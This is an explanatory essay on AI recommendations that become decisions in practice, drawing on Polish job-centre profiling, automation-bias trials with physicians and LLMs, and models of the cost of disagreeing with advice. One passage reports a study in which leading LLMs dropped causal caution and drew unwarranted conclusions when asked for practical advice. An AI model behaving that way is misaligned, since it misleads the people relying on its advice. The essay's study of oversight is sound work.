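# AI recommendations that become decisions in practice: transparency, accountability and human oversight

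## What is a de facto prescription?

A de facto prescription is a recommendation that in practice determines a decision, even though the person making the decision is formally free to choose otherwise. Such recommendations can come from artificial intelligence (AI) or simpler scoring software, which many organisations use to inform decisions about people. The software scores a loan applicant, ranks job candidates or proposes a treatment, and a person then makes the formal decision.

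One example comes from Poland's job centres, which from 2014 to 2019 sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decisions, describes the procedure. At registration, the office recorded eight facts, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. A clerk then interviewed the jobseeker at the computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each reply to a list of permitted answers, such as the 22 for a question about the main obstacle to finding work. The software then used a simple points formula, without machine learning, to calculate a score from 24 data points and displayed a profile.

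The clerk could now accept the profile or change it, but only a change required a justification. The profile affected what help people could get. Those in the second profile could apply for many kinds of assistance, but the offices had little for those in the third, about 30% of the unemployed, who faced problems such as chronic disease or addiction. Yet early figures showed that clerks changed the computer's result in just under 1 in 100 cases, and later research still put the share below 4 in 100. AlgorithmWatch reports that the main reason was a lack of time to consider cases in detail, but that clerks also feared their supervisors' reaction if anyone later questioned a decision.

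### Three signs

The Polish case shows the three signs of a de facto prescription. Reviewers almost always follow the advice. Rejecting it burdens them, for example by taking time, requiring a written reason or exposing them to blame. And neither the reviewer nor the person affected has another practical way to get the case decided. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that the Polish system denied jobseekers the right to question or appeal their profile, and that anyone who refused profiling lost their status as unemployed. Some people did complain under general administrative law, so a very limited alternative existed.

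Each sign has an innocent explanation when it appears alone. A caseworker may accept 99% of recommendations because they match the views she had already formed from reading each file, in which case the software did not determine the decisions. An organisation may make refusal harder because it wants reasons for unusual decisions, and staff sometimes refuse anyway. In one American child welfare service, staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a risk score, yet they were less likely to follow the tool when the score it displayed was wrong. An agency may also offer no alternative to putting every case through the same software, while its staff freely rewrite the results.

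The three signs matter in combination. High acceptance shows that the advice is usually followed, and the other two signs make it hard to attribute this to free agreement. All three are matters of degree, and there is no natural cut-off at which advice becomes a de facto prescription.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, described a similar, older idea called "quasi-automation", in which a system would be fully automatic except that a human rubber-stamps the output. In one of Wagner's cases, a border officer who receives a computer-generated lead about a passenger is free in theory to ignore it, but in practice will do what the algorithm suggests. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, discusses a similar case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Police in Durham, England, used a tool to estimate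 the risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score, which raised the worry that the tool had become "a de facto automated decision-maker".

Whether a recommendation is a de facto prescription depends on how people use the system, so the same software can produce one in one office and not in another. According to AlgorithmWatch, many Polish job centres treated the computer's result as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, traces frontline oversight to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention.

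A recommendation can also remain only advice in practice. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in one American county. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they argued that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and did not account for context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. They did not object to the tool in principle but did not find it very persuasive.

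### Automation, binding rules and good advice

A de facto prescription takes effect only when a person who is formally free to decide otherwise acts on it, whereas a fully automated output takes effect without anyone having a chance to stop it.

A binding rule removes even the formal choice. Australia has used one since November 2025 to allocate home care to older people. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as using a rules-based algorithm to assign funding levels. The law forbids the assessor to change the classification. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a health department official defended this before a Senate inquiry by saying that the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that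 the information in it is accurate. The arrangement may be a bad one, but it is at least visible, because a senator could read the statute and question the assessors' role.

The Polish statute gave the decision to clerks, but that was not how it worked in practice. Local managers can also blur the line between a recommendation and a decision. The EDPS notes that some managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited changes to the profile, which amounts to a binding rule that no legislature had passed.

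EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended a law that would let assessors substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate. Such a law would turn the tool's binding classification into advice, but we could not tell from its text whether assessors had the time and the nerve to reject that advice in practice.

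Justified reliance is harder to distinguish from a de facto prescription because the two look much the same from outside. In justified reliance, the reviewer follows the advice because she has good grounds to think it right in cases like the one before her, and she would depart from it if the evidence pointed the other way. A reviewer who trusts a tool for good reasons but could not act on a doubt is still in the position of the Polish clerk.

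### Three hard cases

Suppose a diagnostic tool is right in 99 cases out of 100, and a doctor accepts 99 of its 100 proposals. Ideally, the one she rejects is the wrong one. But with the same acceptance rate, she could reject a correct proposal and accept the wrong one, and her patients would have done better if she had never intervened. There is some reason to fear the second outcome. EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. This is an instance of automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants.

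Whether the doctor faces a de facto prescription also depends on her hospital. If she can overrule the tool with a click or ask a colleague for a second reading, its recommendation is advice, even if she follows it. If she must defend every refusal to the head of department and the hospital has stopped paying for second readings, the recommendation determines the diagnosis. The term applies however accurate the tool is, and even if patients benefit greatly, because it describes what determines the outcome rather than how good the outcome is.

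A ranked list can be advice about the applicants at the top and a de facto prescription about everyone below them. Suppose a system ranks 300 applicants for a job and the recruiter reads only the top ten applications. She interviews four of the ten and hires the candidate ranked seventh, so she overrules the ranking among the applications she read. The other 290 applicants are rejected without anyone looking at their applications. If her employer gave her time to read only ten and there was no other way to apply, the ranking was final for those 290. A test that looked only at the recommendations she opened would miss this, so the three signs have to be checked for each group of people the system sorts, including those the recruiter never sees.

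A consumer may buy almost everything a shopping assistant suggests, but refusing a suggestion takes only a few minutes of searching, and other shops and sources of advice exist. This is ordinary reliance, whether or not it is sensible. It would become a de facto prescription if the assistant were the only practical way to reach sellers, or if declining its choice meant losing a discount or a warranty. Unlike the doctor and the recruiter, the consumer also bears the result personally, so there is no third party whose case someone else has approved without proper review.

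### Four roles

Four roles recur in these cases. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds and supplies the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people. The reviewer sees the recommendation and may accept or reject it. The affected person is the one the decision is about. One party can hold two roles, as the consumer does.

In Poland, the labour ministry controlled development of the system, local job centres deployed it, clerks reviewed its results and jobseekers were affected by them. Much was already fixed before any clerk saw a profile. An internal ministry report set the aim of dividing the unemployed into groups as close as possible to 20, 60 and 20 per cent. The assessment of each person on the screen therefore also reflected a decision about how to spread a budget. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*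 (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) makes the general point that an organisation adopting an AI system rarely makes all the relevant choices about it. The deployer inherits many of them, and the effects of some become apparent only in use.

### Transparency, oversight, responsibility, accountability, liability

People often use these five words interchangeably, and a system can have one of the things they name without the others.

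Transparency means that information about a system and its use is available. The Polish ministry at first withheld the scoring rules, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them after a dispute that went to court. Publication helped jobseekers understand the system and occasionally game it, but gave them no right to a different profile.

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) adds that the person needs the competence and authority to change the output. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers against confusing human presence with human judgment. With a de facto prescription, a person is present but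 the output goes through without their judgment.

Responsibility is about who has which duties, such as testing the formula, training the clerks and leaving enough time for each file. It exists whether or not anyone asks about it, and buying software does not transfer it to the software. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) assigns responsibility to the public institutions that design and implement such systems.

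In everyday speech, "accountability" is often just praise for conscientious behaviour. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, separates this usage from accountability as a mechanism. His 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines the mechanism as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He also considers transparency alone insufficient because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The consequences can be informal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman,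 for example, usually can't impose them and relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

By Bovens's definition, the Polish government was accountable in the end. The state audit office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, the Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court, the court ruled against it in 2018, and the government scrapped it. Inside the job centres, however, clerks were accountable almost only for disagreeing with the computer. A clerk who changed a profile had to justify the change and might have to face a supervisor about it, but didn't have to explain accepting one.

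Liability is a narrower concept, meaning a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It is one of the consequences that can follow when a forum judges an actor, and it can fall on someone who had little influence over what happened. Wagner's example is the person in the driver's seat of a partly self-driving car. Drivers need around 10 seconds to return to basic manual control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, so in many emergencies they cannot take over in time. Wagner argues that their presence reassures the public and ensures that a specific person will be liable after an accident.

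## Why do people accept advice they may refuse?

Clerks in Poland's job centres were free to change the computer's profile but almost never did. Research on other decisions suggests three mechanisms that could explain this. With a default effect, the reviewer keeps the option already in place, often without working out what she would otherwise have chosen. With automation bias, her reliance on the machine leaves her with a mistaken view of the case. Third, the drawbacks of disagreeing can lead her to follow advice she believes is wrong. All three can affect the same person at once, but they call for different remedies, because training a clerk to spot errors does little good if she already spots them and is afraid to say so.

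### Default effects

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-out design, in which people got the option unless they declined it, with an opt-in design, in which they had to ask for it. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with yes-or-no choices, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points.

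Results varied widely around that average. The default significantly increased uptake in 46 datasets, showed no significant effect in ten, and significantly reduced uptake in two. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation, so the average is a poor guide to a default's effect in any particular office. Jachimowicz and colleagues also checked whether journals had failed to publish disappointing results, and found that, if anything, large effects were missing.

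A default might work for three reasons. The first is ease, since keeping the default takes less effort than switching. The second is endorsement, where people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The third is endowment, where people treat the default as something they already have and are reluctant to give it up because of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. To test these reasons, two raters judged how strongly each experiment's design was likely to trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment was stronger, but ease made no measurable difference.

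That last result is weak evidence that effort does not matter, because few of the experiments varied how hard it was to switch. Governments and employers vary that difficulty a lot. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

A recommendation on a reviewer's screen is inherently an endorsement. It also becomes the status quo if the software fills in the decision field, and accepting it is easier than changing it if only a change requires a form. The Polish profile had all these features. But most of the pooled experiments dealt with matters such as purchases, health choices and green energy, so the effect on officials who decide other people's cases may differ from 27 points.

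Defaults are weaker under some conditions. They affected environmental choices less than consumer ones, possibly because people hold environmental preferences more firmly. They also work less well when people distrust whoever set them. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) lists disappointing results in vaccination, organ donation and personal finance, and suggests that time is a neglected factor. Its evidence comes from four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot experiments. The paper reports that the default had a larger advantage when people were short of time, as the Polish clerks were, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer.

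### Automation bias

Default effects occur with any preselected option, such as a pension plan, even if no computer helped choose it. Automation bias depends on people treating a machine as a source of knowledge. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice without checking it or despite contradictory information, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A caseworker who never opens the files marked "low risk" can make only errors of omission about the people in them.

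Early evidence for both came from flight simulators. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the other instruments were always right.

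The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these six instructions on average. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the findings as a warning about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was 94% reliable. They estimated its reliability at only about 82%, so an inflated opinion of the aid can't fully explain their errors. They knew it made mistakes and had perfect instruments in front of them, yet they either did not look at them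 or did not act on what they saw.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran similar tests with professional pilots. Holding some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present, so a reviewer who sincerely reports having checked the evidence may be mistaken.

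### Experiments with language models

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give advice in fluent prose and can supply reasons for it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by independent experts, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. One of its examples is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably.

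*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people in that experiment with a lower opinion of AI changed more labels, including some that had been right, but were more accurate overall because they let fewer errors through. More than half of the participants did not answer the attitude survey, and their results resembled those of the people who liked AI.

Wrong advice also misleads doctors, who have far more training for their task than these participants had. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three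 of the six recommendations.

Physicians with error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so many of them were misled by advice they had been free not to open. Both groups had AI advice, however, so the trial cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

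*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports starker figures from the mammography experiment mentioned earlier. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its errors, so the figures describe how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from a machine and do not predict error rates in a clinic.

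In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an LLM-based assistant that cites medical sources. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

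The harm depended heavily on the citations. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When physicians saw no support for CORA's answer in its sources, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues told them to ignore whether they believed the answer, but a doctor who already found it persuasive may have read the citation more generously.

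*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower rate of automation bias, about 7%. Medical experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's estimate 67 times, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make such changes more common but seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

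The 7% rate is low partly because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. By the same measure, physicians abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice from CORA in only 2% of their decisions, or 17 in total. But those 17 are 35% of the 48 decisions in which wrong advice could have had that effect. The share of all decisions indicates how much harm occurs in total, but measuring how well a reviewer protects people when the system errs requires the share of decisions in which that harm was possible.

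Advice is harder to doubt when it lacks suitable warnings. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading LLMs, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When the prompt asked for an academic assessment, 92% to 100% of each model's responses avoided drawing a causal conclusion. When it asked for practical advice on the same statistics, only 7% to 18% avoided one. Asking the models to reconsider the causal relationship usually restored their caution. The study included no human reviewers, so it measured whether the models gave warnings but not how reviewers would use them.

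Most of these trials used models that developers have since surpassed. Better models make fewer errors, so automation bias has fewer chances to occur, but that alone does not make doctors more likely to catch the remaining errors, and may even make those errors harder to catch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output gets harder to verify. Warnings about individual answers may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, cues about the accuracy of the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

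Evidence from actual clinics is scarcer and less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about what happens when the chatbot is wrong, because rare errors might barely change the notes as a whole.

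### Algorithm aversion

People also reject good advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, cite research on both tendencies. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err, which they called algorithm aversion. In 2018 the same researchers reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore described a preference for algorithmic over human judgement in 2019, which they named algorithm appreciation.

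*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that much good advice can go unused. In this trial, some of the 50 physicians had access to GPT-4 and the others had only conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The physicians with access may have doubted good answers or failed to get them from the model.

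*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results. In a 2025 trial, physicians using GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

The same people can trust a system too much and too little. In 171 decisions in the CORA study, the physician was wrong at first and the advice was right, but the physician did not adopt the advice in 61 of them. Eiermann and colleagues also found that child welfare workers seldom gave up their own view because of a score. Automation bias therefore depends on circumstances, and a person who sees a recommendation will not necessarily follow it.

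This makes the Polish clerks' behaviour harder to explain by trust alone. In the CORA study, at least 92 of the physicians' 736 final answers, or one in eight, differed from the advice, a far larger share than in the job centres. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the clerks lost something by disagreeing and the physicians did not.

### The cost of disagreeing

McLaughlin and Spiess modeled this situation mathematically. In their main example, a judge must release or detain a defendant before trial, and an algorithm recommends one or the other. The judge has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. In a standard model of advice, the recommendation changes only what she believes about the risk. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that it also changes what she prefers, because she is personally worse off if she goes against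 it.

The following simplified example is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the probability that the defendant will offend or fail to appear if released. She has already taken the algorithm's advice into account in forming this estimate. Wrongly releasing someone costs 1, wrongly detaining someone costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of releasing is then *p*, and the expected cost of detaining is 1 − *p*. She releases the defendant if

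*p* ≤ 1 − *p*, which means 2*p* ≤ 1, or *p* ≤ 0.5.

She detains anyone whose risk is above 0.5. Now suppose that the algorithm recommends detention and that releasing against this advice costs her an extra 0.3, whatever the defendant does afterwards. She releases only if

*p* + 0.3 ≤ 1 − *p*, which means 2*p* ≤ 0.7, or *p* ≤ 0.35.

If a judge puts a defendant's risk at 0.4, her expected loss is 0.4 from releasing him and 0.6 from detaining him, so she thinks he should go free. But if the algorithm recommends detention, the extra loss from going against it raises the loss from release to 0.7, and she detains him. The same happens to every defendant whose risk she puts between 0.35 and 0.5 and whom the algorithm recommends detaining. She has not misjudged any of them, so better training in reading risk scores would not help.

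In general, if the judge's loss is *a* for wrongful detention, *b* for wrongful release and *d* for disagreeing with the recommendation, the threshold for detention is (*a* − *d*)/(*a* + *b*). In the example, the threshold is below zero whenever *d* is above 1. The judge then detains even a defendant she is certain is harmless, so a recommendation to detain becomes the decision, although the law still leaves the choice to her.

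McLaughlin and Spiess treat this flat penalty as a variation. In their main model, the judge incurs the extra 0.3 only if she releases someone against advice and he then offends or fails to appear. Her expected loss from releasing him is then 1.3*p*, so she releases him if 1.3*p* ≤ 1 − *p*, or *p* ≤ 1/2.3, about 0.43. This shifts the threshold less than the flat penalty does. If she is certain he will neither offend nor fail to appear, she can still release him however large the penalty is, because she does not expect to incur it.

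Real offices impose both kinds of penalty. A required written justification is a flat penalty, since the Polish clerk had to write one even when her change was correct. Blame after a bad outcome is a conditional penalty, and McLaughlin and Spiess mention audits, public criticism and malpractice suits as possible sources.

Loss aversion can have the same effect without an outside threat, if the judge compares her results with what would have happened had she followed the advice. If she weighs losses relative to that benchmark twice as heavily as gains, the effect in the main model is equivalent to an extra penalty of 1, and the threshold for release against advice falls to one third. Here the third mechanism overlaps with the endowment explanation of default effects.

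Reviewers are often held responsible for only one kind of mistake. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if she detains someone who would have done nothing wrong, nobody finds out. Likewise, a doctor is unlikely to be sued for ordering an unnecessary test, and a manager who rejects a good applicant never sees the work that person would have done. Reviewers therefore have more to fear from ignoring a warning than from ignoring reassurance, so a system that issues many warnings will push decisions towards caution.

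McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when people face stronger disincentives to disagree with advice, they follow it at least as often, and their decisions never improve and can get worse. When a judge follows a recommendation for this reason, her own information no longer affects the outcome. In some settings, she would decide better with no recommendation. These results assume that her basic priorities are sound. If she cared too little about wrongful detention, for instance, pressure to follow a well-designed algorithm could improve her decisions.

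This is a theory, and the 0.3 is not a measurement of any real judge, but some evidence fits it. Participants who checked AI labels corrected fewer errors when corrections took more effort, although this result fits equally well with the explanation that people accept defaults because it is easier. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a 2023 study by Albright, who isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that the recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

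One of three proposed changes to the advice itself is for the system to make a recommendation less often if people are reluctant to refuse it. For example, an algorithm whose advice to detain is hard to reject should recommend detention only at a higher risk than it otherwise would.

The system could also answer "don't know" in uncertain cases, so that the judge has no recommendation to disagree with. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that some rule for using this neutral answer does at least as well as the judge alone or the algorithm alone, provided that the answer carries no penalty of its own.

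Their last proposal concerns systems that display a risk score without an explicit recommendation. The same pressure can arise here, because a doctor may read a high score as an instruction to order a test. Withholding middle-range scores, which are least informative about the right choice, can improve decisions even though it gives the doctor less information. All three proposals assume that reviewers understand the system's rules, including what it means when the system withholds output.

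None of them removes the burden of disagreeing, which the deployer often controls. In the judge's example, if her court required an equally burdensome justification for following the advice, both options would carry the same extra burden of 0.3. These would cancel out and the threshold would return to 0.5, but every case would require more paperwork.

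## How does dependence on the advice build up?

The judge in the last example faced a fixed penalty of 0.3 for disagreeing with the algorithm. In an office that uses a tool for years, that penalty can grow, and the reviewer's own judgement, which gives her a reason to disagree, can get worse. This can happen in five ways: reviewers lose skill, managers set caseloads to the speed the tool allows, performance targets come to depend on its output, the organisation gives up its old procedure, and the developer retrains the tool on decisions it has already influenced.

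### Loss of skill

A reviewer who mostly confirms answers gets little practice at finding them. She may then notice fewer of the tool's errors and trust herself less about the ones she does notice. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, call this loss of confidence "metacognitive deskilling". They cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with support software did worse at audit tasks than similarly experienced colleagues. In another study they cite, financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers' data as they relied more on AI.

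More direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, whether the software was on depended on the date of the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while staff got used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

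Before the AI software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After its introduction, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days when they worked without it. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for differences between the patients. The rate fell at all four centres, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

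With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, which was higher than the 22.4% with it off but no better than what the centres had achieved before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of such software, because the doctors in the comparison group also used it on other patients and may have become less careful without it.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the result. He also asked whether doctors with 27 years of experience could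 lose a skill in three months, or had just changed their habits. *Augmentation or erosion* adds seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The largest falls came at the centres with the highest starting rates, where some decline was likely anyway if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

A change in habits would still matter to a patient whose appointment fell on a day without the software. But it would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, and two other studies found no decline.

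*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which after adjustment did not differ significantly from their starting rate. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

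Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the harm might be temporary. The Japanese results in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) do not fit that explanation. One centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, although AI was in use in the other rooms throughout. However, ordinary learning over such a long period could have hidden some loss. The evidence for lasting skill loss among experienced endoscopists is therefore weak, and the evidence for a short-term drop rests on the Polish study.

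Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which students gave better feedback on each other's work with AI prompts, but did markedly worse once the prompts were removed. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that training with AI improved later performance in colonoscopy, but they studied only six endoscopists.

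### Caseloads and targets

A reviewer with intact skills still needs time to use them. Suppose a caseworker has 480 minutes a day. She needs 60 minutes to assess a file herself and 20 to look over a recommendation and accept it. Before the tool arrived, she handled 8 files a day. She can still assess every file herself if her quota stays at 8, but not if it rises. Because accepting recommendations is faster, a manager with a backlog has an obvious reason to raise it.

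Say the manager raises the quota to *N* files. A glance at each takes 20*N* minutes in total, and each recommendation she rejects takes another 40, because she must then assess the file properly. The most she can reject in a day is

(480 − 20*N*)/40 = 12 − *N*/2.

With a quota of 16 files a day, she can reject four recommendations, or 25%. With 20 she can reject two, or 10%, and with 24 she can reject none without working late or missing her quota. If the tool is wrong in 15% of files, she gets three wrong recommendations a day at a quota of 20 but has time to correct only two, even if she could spot all three at a glance.

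These numbers are invented, but a similar limit exists wherever rejecting a recommendation takes longer than accepting it and the quota assumes that people mostly accept. Lack of time was also the main reason the Polish clerks gave for leaving profiles unchanged. A manager could instead have staff spend the saved time on difficult files, and the tool would then improve review. But once the office has cut posts to match the higher quota, it can restore that time only by recruiting and training new staff.

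Performance targets can directly discourage people from disagreeing with a tool. If an employer rates caseworkers by how often they agree with the tool, a caseworker who corrects an error damages her own record. Like the judge, she faces the same penalty each time she disagrees. The target also makes agreement less reliable as evidence about the tool, yet managers may take it as proof that the recommendations are good.

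A target can have this effect even if it doesn't mention agreement with the advice. If the Polish ministry had held each job centre to its planned 20-60-20 split of the unemployed, a clerk who moved one jobseeker into a better-supported group would have pushed her office off target, unless a colleague moved someone else out of that group.

### Losing the old procedure

When an organisation adopts a tool, its old way of deciding usually still exists. People remember the criteria, the forms collect the information needed to apply them, and a case can go to a colleague instead of the software. The old way gradually disappears as the office redesigns its forms around the data the software requires, experienced staff retire, and the supplier stores the files in its own format. Each step may be sensible and save money. After enough of them, a reviewer who rejects a recommendation has no other procedure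 to apply to the case.

The deployer is then in a similar position with its supplier. To switch, it would have to transfer its records, retrain its staff and perhaps run two systems at once for months, so it may put up with faults that would have stopped it from buying the tool. The Polish government could scrap its own profiling system, but a council that rents a system from the only firm able to read the council's files would find this harder.

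An outage shows how much skill an organisation has lost by relying on AI. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist who also commented for the Science Media Centre, warned that clinicians used to AI may perform worse than they did before they had it if a cyber-attack suddenly makes it unavailable. Keeping staff in practice for an outage costs money every year, and a manager has little reason to spend it unless someone has a duty to maintain a fallback.

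### Retraining on the system's own results

Developers retrain many systems on recent cases. If reviewers decided some of those cases by following the system, its errors in them enter the new training data as correct answers.

Take an employer who receives 100 suitable applications a year from people with a gap in their careers. The screening system wrongly recommends rejecting *E* of them. Reviewers catch a share *c* of these errors, and the remaining (1 − *c*)*E* applicants go into the records as rightly rejected. The developer then trains a new version to imitate the records. It does so faithfully, except that it also wrongly rejects *n* applicants of a kind that the records show as accepted. The number of wrong recommendations in the next year is

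*E*(next) = (1 − *c*)*E* + *n*.

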